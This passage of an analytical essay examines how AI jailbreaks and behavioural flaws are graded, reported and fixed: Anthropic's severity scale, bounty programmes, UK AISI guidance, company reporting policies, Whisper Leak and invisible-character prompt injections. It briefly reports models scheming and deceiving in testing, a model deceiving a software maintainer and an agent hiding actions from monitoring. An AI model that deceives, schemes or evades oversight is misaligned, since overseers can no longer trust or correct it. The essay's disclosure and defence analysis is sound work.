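Graders add the four scores and convert the total into a level. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Otherwise, graders can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They can raise it, for instance, if the developer has no way to reduce the risk soon, or if the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

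Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real flaw in very widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find Log4Shell in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have been severe, because it would have given attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. If a jailbreak led a model to produce the same output today, it would be CJS-0, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it, so attackers would gain nothing.

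This makes sense if the aim is to measure how much a jailbreak adds to the danger. It also means a grade can go out of date, so an evaluator should record the assessment date and which tools it used for comparison. The method may also have a loophole. Suppose two companies' models can do equally dangerous work, and both have been jailbroken. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both could report no capability gain, even though attackers have gained a great deal. Graders could close the loophole by comparing each model only with tools that provide the same ability without a jailbreak.

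Even with an agreed scale, the two sides would probably have graded Amazon's finding differently in June. If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak added no capability and was CJS-0. Officials who thought the technique could unlock more of Mythos would have given it a higher score. The scale would have narrowed their argument to whether Fable 5, jailbroken this way, could find anything that weaker models couldn't, which they could have tested.

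### Who decides what counts

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft, but they want an independent expert to hear appeals because, even with a published scale, developers still grade reports about their own models. Under their proposal, a developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would count such decisions in its published statistics.

Anthropic has used two definitions of "jailbreak". In its account of Fable 5's return, a jailbreak is any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including "minor" ones that unblock almost nothing harmful. But when a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, a spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Minor jailbreaks don't meet that definition. The spokesperson may have been right that the researcher's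 method was harmless, but a developer who can switch between definitions can truthfully deny that anyone has jailbroken its model while fixing a flaw that its broader definition counts as a jailbreak.

The scale does limit this discretion, because graders can't assign a level below the calculated one. But the developer still chooses the scores behind it, and the score for capability gain is the easiest to dispute. An outside body could check that score by running the same tasks on other models. According to a US official, the government ran its own tests in June, so developers already face some outside checking when the stakes are high enough.

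### Separate routes for cyber and biological jailbreaks

Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks much more openly than biological ones. The table is based mainly on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description, but the information on rewards comes from the companies' own terms.

| | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Biological jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, in separate programmes |
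| Who can take part | Anyone | Applicants the company accepts |
| NDA | No | Yes |
| Reward | None | Up to $35,000 from Anthropic or $50,000 from OpenAI |
| Publication | Once the researcher and Anthropic agree on timing | Only with the company's consent |
| Telling other affected developers | Allowed | Not clearly allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, which fits the timing, since Anthropic announced the cyber programme on 30 June, the day the government lifted its controls. But officials were pressing for stronger safeguards, and a closed programme that shared its findings with them might have satisfied them just as well. Government pressure therefore better explains why Anthropic launched a programme than why it made the programme so open. The openness may owe more to the expectations of security professionals, who are used to publishing their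 findings and whose support Anthropic needed that month.

The subject matter also differs, since published hacking techniques help defenders in a way that weapons instructions don't. This difference may have made openness acceptable to Anthropic, but it existed before Anthropic opened the programme in June, so something else must have prompted the change.

The stricter terms might partly reflect payment, since a company that pays for reports can ask for more in return. But payment alone doesn't require them, because Anthropic also pays for reports of ordinary security flaws, and those researchers can publish with its written confirmation and tell other developers about similar flaws.

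Pressure and subject matter together seem the most likely explanation. Neither justifies stopping a participant in a biological programme from telling a government or another affected developer about a jailbreak, because a confidential report to either need not spread the dangerous material. Anthropic's promise to notify officials of significant jailbreaks reduces the problem, but the company decides which ones are significant.

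### The British guidance on safeguard bypass

On 2 September 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *From bugs to bypasses*, by Kate S of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and Robert Kirk of UK AISI. They consider how far software disclosure practices would suit jailbreaks. They use the term "safeguard bypass" and distinguish bounty programmes from disclosure programmes. They conclude that such programmes could help keep safeguards effective after launch, just as vulnerability disclosure makes ordinary software more secure.

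Kate S and Kirk's suggestions draw on the NCSC's toolkit for vulnerability disclosure and on UK AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents, according to Professional Security. Their support for disclosure programmes is conditional. Infosecurity Magazine reports that developers should first have good basic security in place, because sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work. Developers should also review their own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses they find before inviting outsiders. The programme needs a clear scope so that participants know what counts as success. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers. Kate S and Kirk also warned that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

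Anthropic seems to have met the condition about internal review, since it says its own staff and outsiders, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The review may have removed many worse bypasses, but Amazon still found one within two days, which suggests that developers should have a reporting channel ready on launch day. Anthropic opened its cyber jailbreak programme three weeks later.

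The agencies raised several questions without answering them. They asked how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing how customers will use the model, what incentives participants need, and how developers should repair the weaknesses they learn about. They also asked how companies could cooperate on attacks that work against several models, and how open the programmes should be. Anthropic's scale partly addresses severity, but it covers only cyberattacks and grades the technique more than the setting, even though a bypass that matters little in a chatbot might matter a great deal in an agent that controls a company's servers. Anthropic's cyber programme and the biological programmes take nearly opposite approaches to openness and to warning other companies.

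### What the classification changes for an evaluator

If evaluators treat jailbreaks as security flaws, they start with a private report and an embargo. Software embargoes usually end when a patch appears, but a developer may never be able to say that it has fixed a jailbreak completely. The evaluator would need to agree with the developer on a different end point, such as a filter blocking the technique in 99% of a fixed set of tests, and a final date in case it never does. The evaluator would also need to set a minimum severity, because otherwise every minor jailbreak would start a formal process, and officials might treat each one as a reason to withdraw a product.

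If evaluators treat jailbreaks as behavioural flaws, they have no default embargo and judge each one separately. They could publish a minor jailbreak immediately if weaker models give the same help without one. For a universal jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, they would tell the affected developers and perhaps a government, and keep the prompts secret even after the developers fix the flaw. But evaluators then have to estimate the harm of each jailbreak, and they can't point to a customary deadline if a developer stalls.

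The classification makes little difference for the most dangerous jailbreaks, since either approach would keep the method private. It matters more for a finding like Amazon's. Under the security approach, Amazon would have given Anthropic an agreed period to respond, and involved the government sooner only if it had evidence of attacks or Anthropic refused to act. Under the case-by-case approach, Amazon would first have tested whether weaker models could do the same work. If they could, Amazon would have had little reason to warn the Treasury Secretary about Fable 5 in particular. Anthropic had made that comparison by the evening of 12 June, so testing first needn't have delayed an urgent warning by more than a few days.

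## Do developers act on private reports?

An evaluator who finds a dangerous jailbreak will probably tell the developer first, whether they consider it a security flaw or a behavioural one. That protects people only if the developer receives the report, understands it and changes something. Developers have acted on private reports of a fair number of security flaws, although some took months and others never replied. There is much less evidence that developers fix behavioural flaws reported privately, and many companies exclude such flaws from their reporting programmes.

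### Which reports companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that build AI products. The researchers chose the companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists for nine AI product categories. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on the main bug bounty platforms and in the standard file where websites name a security contact.

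Researchers looked for a way to report flaws to 264 companies and found a policy or at least a contact address for 168. They found none for the other 96 (36%), though they may have missed a few. Only 8% of the companies that provide models had no channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science platforms. An evaluator who tests a leading chatbot will therefore usually have somewhere to send a report.

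Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues took 422 passages from these policies and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers classified 100 passages independently and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

They then divided all 264 companies into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" companies (17%) tell researchers what to do with AI reports. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, explain their scope in detail. Another 29, such as Amazon and Apple, mostly add AI products or flaws to an existing list. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, exclude AI issues from their reward programmes but accept them through a separate channel.

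The 115 "silent" companies (44%) accept reports but haven't updated their policies to cover AI. They may still fix AI flaws. For example, Cursor, a company in this group that makes an AI coding tool, patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code. The 103 "restrictive" companies (39%) are the 96 without a channel and seven that refuse AI reports.

The table shows how often the policies that mention a particular flaw accept reports of it.

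| Flaw | Mentions that accept it | All mentions | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination (fabricated answers) | 1 | 7 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one acceptance in seven mentions is 14%. All these shares rest on very few mentions. If one more company had accepted jailbreaks instead of excluding them, the share for jailbreaks would have risen from 27% to 36%. The shares also leave out companies that never mention the flaw. At most ten of the 264 companies, or about 4%, explicitly accept prompt injections, although the share among mentions is 71%.

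The order of the list is more informative than the exact percentages. Companies readily accept reports of flaws that expose someone's data, but are less willing to accept complaints about what the model says. Piao and colleagues note that companies are most likely to accept an AI flaw when they define it by the security goal it breaches. An evaluator who reports a prompt injection should therefore start with the data it exposes, but one who reports biased answers has no such breach to point to.

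The problems these policies cover are quite different from the harms that occur in the real world. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave a lot of attention in their policies to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead a model), which made up less than 10% of incidents.

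The mismatch is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The database relies heavily on press coverage, which focuses disproportionately on misinformation, and companies may fix security flaws before anyone outside hears of them. But only a very large bias could explain a gap between 41% and 5%.

Companies can also close an existing reporting channel. Google stopped taking reports of flaws in its open-source products in October 2026, after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Its main reward programme was receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023.

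### Google's reasons for excluding behaviour

Google explains its exclusions more fully than most companies. In March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered prompt injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account, as well as the extraction of private training data. They excluded the extraction of public training data, jailbreaks and false answers that people produce in their own sessions, and harmful uses of a model that other tools already make possible. Anthropic similarly gives jailbreaks that enable such uses the lowest grade on its severity scale.

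Google kept this approach in the dedicated AI programme it announced in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues among the exclusions. Attacks that alter a victim's account or leak sensitive data remain in scope, and those that alter an account can earn the top reward. Google seems to give more weight to the effect on a victim than to the technique.

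The argument for excluding jailbreaks is that they don't suit a bounty, in which the company pays the first person to report a distinct problem and then removes the problem. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from December 2024, gives three reasons. Two people may send different wordings of the same trick, and it is hard to write a rule for deciding whether the second is a duplicate. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, so reviewers struggle to assess the harm to users. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so paying for each one could cost a great deal without making the model noticeably safer.

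Reviewers also have trouble confirming reports. Google gives the example of a response that appears about once in 100 attempts. A reviewer can make 100 attempts, see nothing and not know whether the report is wrong, the test is wrong or they have been unlucky. The behaviour can disappear and reappear as Google adjusts the model. A report sent through the product itself can identify the model and include the context, which reviewers need.

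Google distinguishes a security loophole, which needs a fix, from a risk of abuse that is "often inherent to product features". A company can't remove a chatbot's ability to write persuasive text without making the chatbot less useful, so it has to limit misuse at scale. On this view, money is better spent on training and filters than on rewards for individual jailbreaks, and the problem needs the long-term, multidisciplinary work that Google describes.

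Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, which challenges the assumption that each report removes only one. Suppose a model has 10,000 working jailbreaks. If they are unrelated, blocking 100 leaves 99% in place. If they are all variations on 20 techniques, and five examples are enough to block each technique, 100 reports could block nearly all of them. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 is closer to the second case, because one new filter stopped nearly all attempts with the reported technique. The repair gives little indication of how many other techniques remained.

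Google also expected to make progress on the other obstacles. In the same post, it said it planned to give grants for jailbreak research, partly to learn how to grade jailbreaks and identify duplicates.

Google's reasons for not paying for jailbreaks, even if sound, don't justify lacking a proper channel for reporting serious ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools in Google's product. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. There is a separate form for unlawful content, on which Google warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither tool has a place to describe the method behind a jailbreak, which is what an engineer would most need.

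In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of ordinary vulnerabilities within three working days, tell the finder whether the flaw is real and make its best efforts to keep them informed. It also accepts jailbreak reports by email, but makes none of these promises for them.

### Security reports that led to fixes

Besides EchoLeak, another success involved a confidentiality flaw that two Microsoft researchers, McDonald and Bar Or, found across most of the industry. Chatbots usually send their answers in small pieces as they write them. Encryption hides the words, but someone watching the network can still see the size and timing of the pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained software to recognise from these patterns whether a conversation was about money laundering.

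Researchers tested the attack on 28 models and projected how well it would work if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the chosen topic. For 17 of the models, an eavesdropper could pick out 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. A government could use the same method to look for people discussing political dissent. Users can do little to protect themselves because they can't control how a chatbot's developer sends its answers.

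McDonald and Bar Or began notifying the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Microsoft employs the researchers but was the slowest of the four, so a friendly contact inside a company doesn't guarantee a quick response. Other providers declined to act or never replied. The three defences that McDonald and Bar Or evaluated each make the attack less effective, but none removes the leak completely.

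Google's figures suggest that companies act on AI reports about as often as on others, at least for the flaws they accept. In the first year after it extended its rewards to generative AI, Google received over 140 reports. About one in six led a product team to reduce the problem, which Google says is similar to the rate across its other programmes. The total may include duplicates, mistakes and reports outside the programme's scope, so the remaining reports were not necessarily real flaws that Google ignored. In 2025, Google paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *Google*, up from a little over $50,000 in that first year.

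Developers still take no action on some reports of security flaws. On 18 September 2025, the security firm FireTail told Google that attackers could hide instructions for Google's AI assistant, Gemini, in characters that people can't see. FireTail says it published the flaw because Google responded with "no action". Cyber Security News reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to strip out these characters, which suggests that a defence was feasible. But Google's reasons aren't public, and FireTail sells a product that detects this attack.

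### Reports about what models do

The closest thing to a controlled comparison predates ChatGPT. Nicholas Boucher and colleagues at Cambridge found that invisible changes to text could mislead language systems, such as those that translate documents or detect abuse. They also found that similar tricks could make source code look harmless to a human reviewer while the computer processed it differently. They reported the first problem to four suppliers of language systems and the second to nineteen suppliers of software tools.

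Most of the software teams acted, though some needed prodding. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) reports that a 99-day coordinated disclosure led to patches for dozens of products. Of the four language suppliers, only Google had acted by the time the researchers presented the results the following year. They later heard that Microsoft was working on a fix.

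The researchers suggest several explanations on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog: data scientists may have a different culture from programmers, large models take longer and cost more to rebuild and test, and the press showed less interest in attacks on machine learning. The comparison is useful because the same team reported two related problems. But four suppliers is a small sample, and a trick that can plant malicious code in widely used software may have seemed more urgent than one that spoils a translation.

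xAI provides a more recent contrast. It introduced a defence against Whisper Leak in August 2025, but in October it sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report of a chemical-weapons jailbreak. Barton-Cooper had used the right address, since the company's bounty rules exclude "model issues" and direct them there. The chemical weapon report described much the worse possible harm. The difference could be due to the kind of flaw, but Microsoft researchers may also find it easier to get a company's attention than an individual does.

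Developers may not act on a report even when the evaluator has good contacts with them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before launch. He and Barton-Cooper say developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetable for improving safeguards and don't guarantee they will act. In these cases the developer has received the report and probably understood it, so a better reporting form wouldn't help much.

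The best example of a purely behavioural report leading to a change comes from an invited evaluator, Apollo Research. It tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic launched the model in 2025, and advised against releasing that version because it schemed and deceived at such high rates. Anthropic stated in the model's system card, its public account of the testing, that later training had largely dealt with the problem. It did not publish a repeat of Apollo's tests on the final version, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the change worked. OpenAI's reduction of o3's covert actions is better documented, but it came from a joint research project, not a private report.

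### Whether written notice creates liability

The legal fear that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe comes from negligence law. An injured person generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the precaution costs less, leaving it out looks negligent.

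A private report can change a developer's estimate of how likely a harm is. Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 million and the harm it prevents would cost $500 million. If the developer reasonably thinks the chance of that harm is 0.1%, the expected loss is $500,000, and the developer can defend a decision not to build the safeguard. If an evaluator then shows that the chance is closer to 2%, the expected loss rises to $10 million, and that decision becomes much harder to justify.

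*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) warned that without established norms for disclosure, organisations "may actively prefer to avoid learning about vulnerabilities" in their AI systems. Developers also care about their legal liability. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, but it retreated after a public backlash.

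Ignoring an emailed report is a poor legal defence, because the sender has a dated copy and an automated reply helps to prove that it arrived. Fear of liability therefore better explains why a company would offer no reporting channel than why it would offer one and not answer. A developer that promptly fixes a reported flaw also creates good evidence that it took care.

That reassurance is weaker for a behavioural flaw. Microsoft could end its exposure from EchoLeak by repairing it, but a developer that learns its model fabricates medical advice may be unable to repair the flaw fully. It then has a written record of a danger that it can only reduce. Fear of liability may therefore make developers more reluctant to invite behavioural reports than security reports, even though the law makes no such distinction. A developer could limit the risk by warning users and restricting the affected use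 while it works on the model.

### Incident-reporting laws

Two US state laws require developers to report certain incidents, but neither was written for warnings from outsiders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The table shows whether each of the law's four kinds of incident would cover a flaw that an outsider reports before it has hurt anyone.

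| Critical safety incident in SB 53 | Would the report trigger the duty? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), causing death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly, but not if it happened in a test designed to elicit the behaviour |

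A report of a flaw that has not yet caused harm therefore usually does not trigger the duty. EchoLeak would not have qualified, nor would Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, even though it got the model to explain how to build a weapon. Mythos 5's supply-chain attack probably wouldn't have qualified either, because the model deceived a software maintainer rather than Anthropic.

The fourth kind could cover a few behavioural flaws. For example, a business customer might send a developer records showing that an agent had hidden its actions from the developer's monitoring during ordinary work. If the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it even if nobody had been injured. The developer could still dispute whether it "discovered" the incident when it received the records or when its engineers confirmed them. If an evaluator had provoked the same behaviour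 on purpose, the exception for tests would usually apply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, less time than California allows. Its amended list of incidents closely follows California's, so an unexploited jailbreak probably won't trigger the duty to report either. The shorter deadline matters if an outsider tells a developer about harm that has already happened.

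SB 53 may have a stronger indirect effect. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a developer advertises that its safeguards reliably block help with chemical weapons, and then receives a well-documented report of a universal jailbreak. It doesn't have to report the jailbreak to the state, but repeating the claim would be harder to defend. That gives it a reason to investigate, or at least to stop making it.

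### Fixes that nobody hears about

The public record probably makes developers look less responsive than they are. A researcher whose report leads to a quiet repair may have no reason to write about it, and a bounty contract may forbid it. A researcher who gets no answer has a reason to complain publicly, and often no contract that forbids it. Suppose developers fix 70 of 100 reported flaws and ignore 30. If researchers publish 10% of the fixes and half of the ignored reports, the public will see 7 fixes and 15 ignored reports. The fix rate will appear to be 32% instead of 70%.

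Information from developers can have the opposite bias, because they choose which successes to announce. "Fixed" may also mean anything from a complete repair to a filter that blocks the finder's example. To check a fix for a behavioural flaw, outsiders would need test results from before and after the change, which developers seldom publish for individual reports.

A fix that follows a report was not necessarily caused by it. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) studies ordinary computer systems, but unlike the AI cases, it compares organisations that received reports with organisations that did not. The researchers found 475 security problems across 129 organisations and, in March 2026, sent private reports covering 40 of the organisations. Eight months later, about half of the critical and high-severity problems were gone, at the same rate in both groups. The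 reports would have seemed fairly successful if the study had followed only the 40 organisations that received them.

AI developers such as OpenAI and Google are more likely than port operators and shipping companies to understand a security report. In some AI cases, the link between the report and the fix is also clear. Microsoft worked on EchoLeak with the team that found it, and several companies introduced defences against Whisper Leak, a previously unknown attack, within months of hearing about it. The link is much weaker for behavioural flaws, because developers retrain their models anyway and may already know about the problem. In its own tests of Claude Opus 4, for instance, Anthropic had seen much of what Apollo reported.

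According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports 30 days after the flaw is fixed, if they were submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earned at least $10,000. The first should appear in early 2027. Outsiders will then see what finders told Google and, if the entries include dates, how long the repairs took. But the rule won't cover reports that Google rejects or pays less for, or the jailbreaks and fabrications that its AI reward programme excludes.
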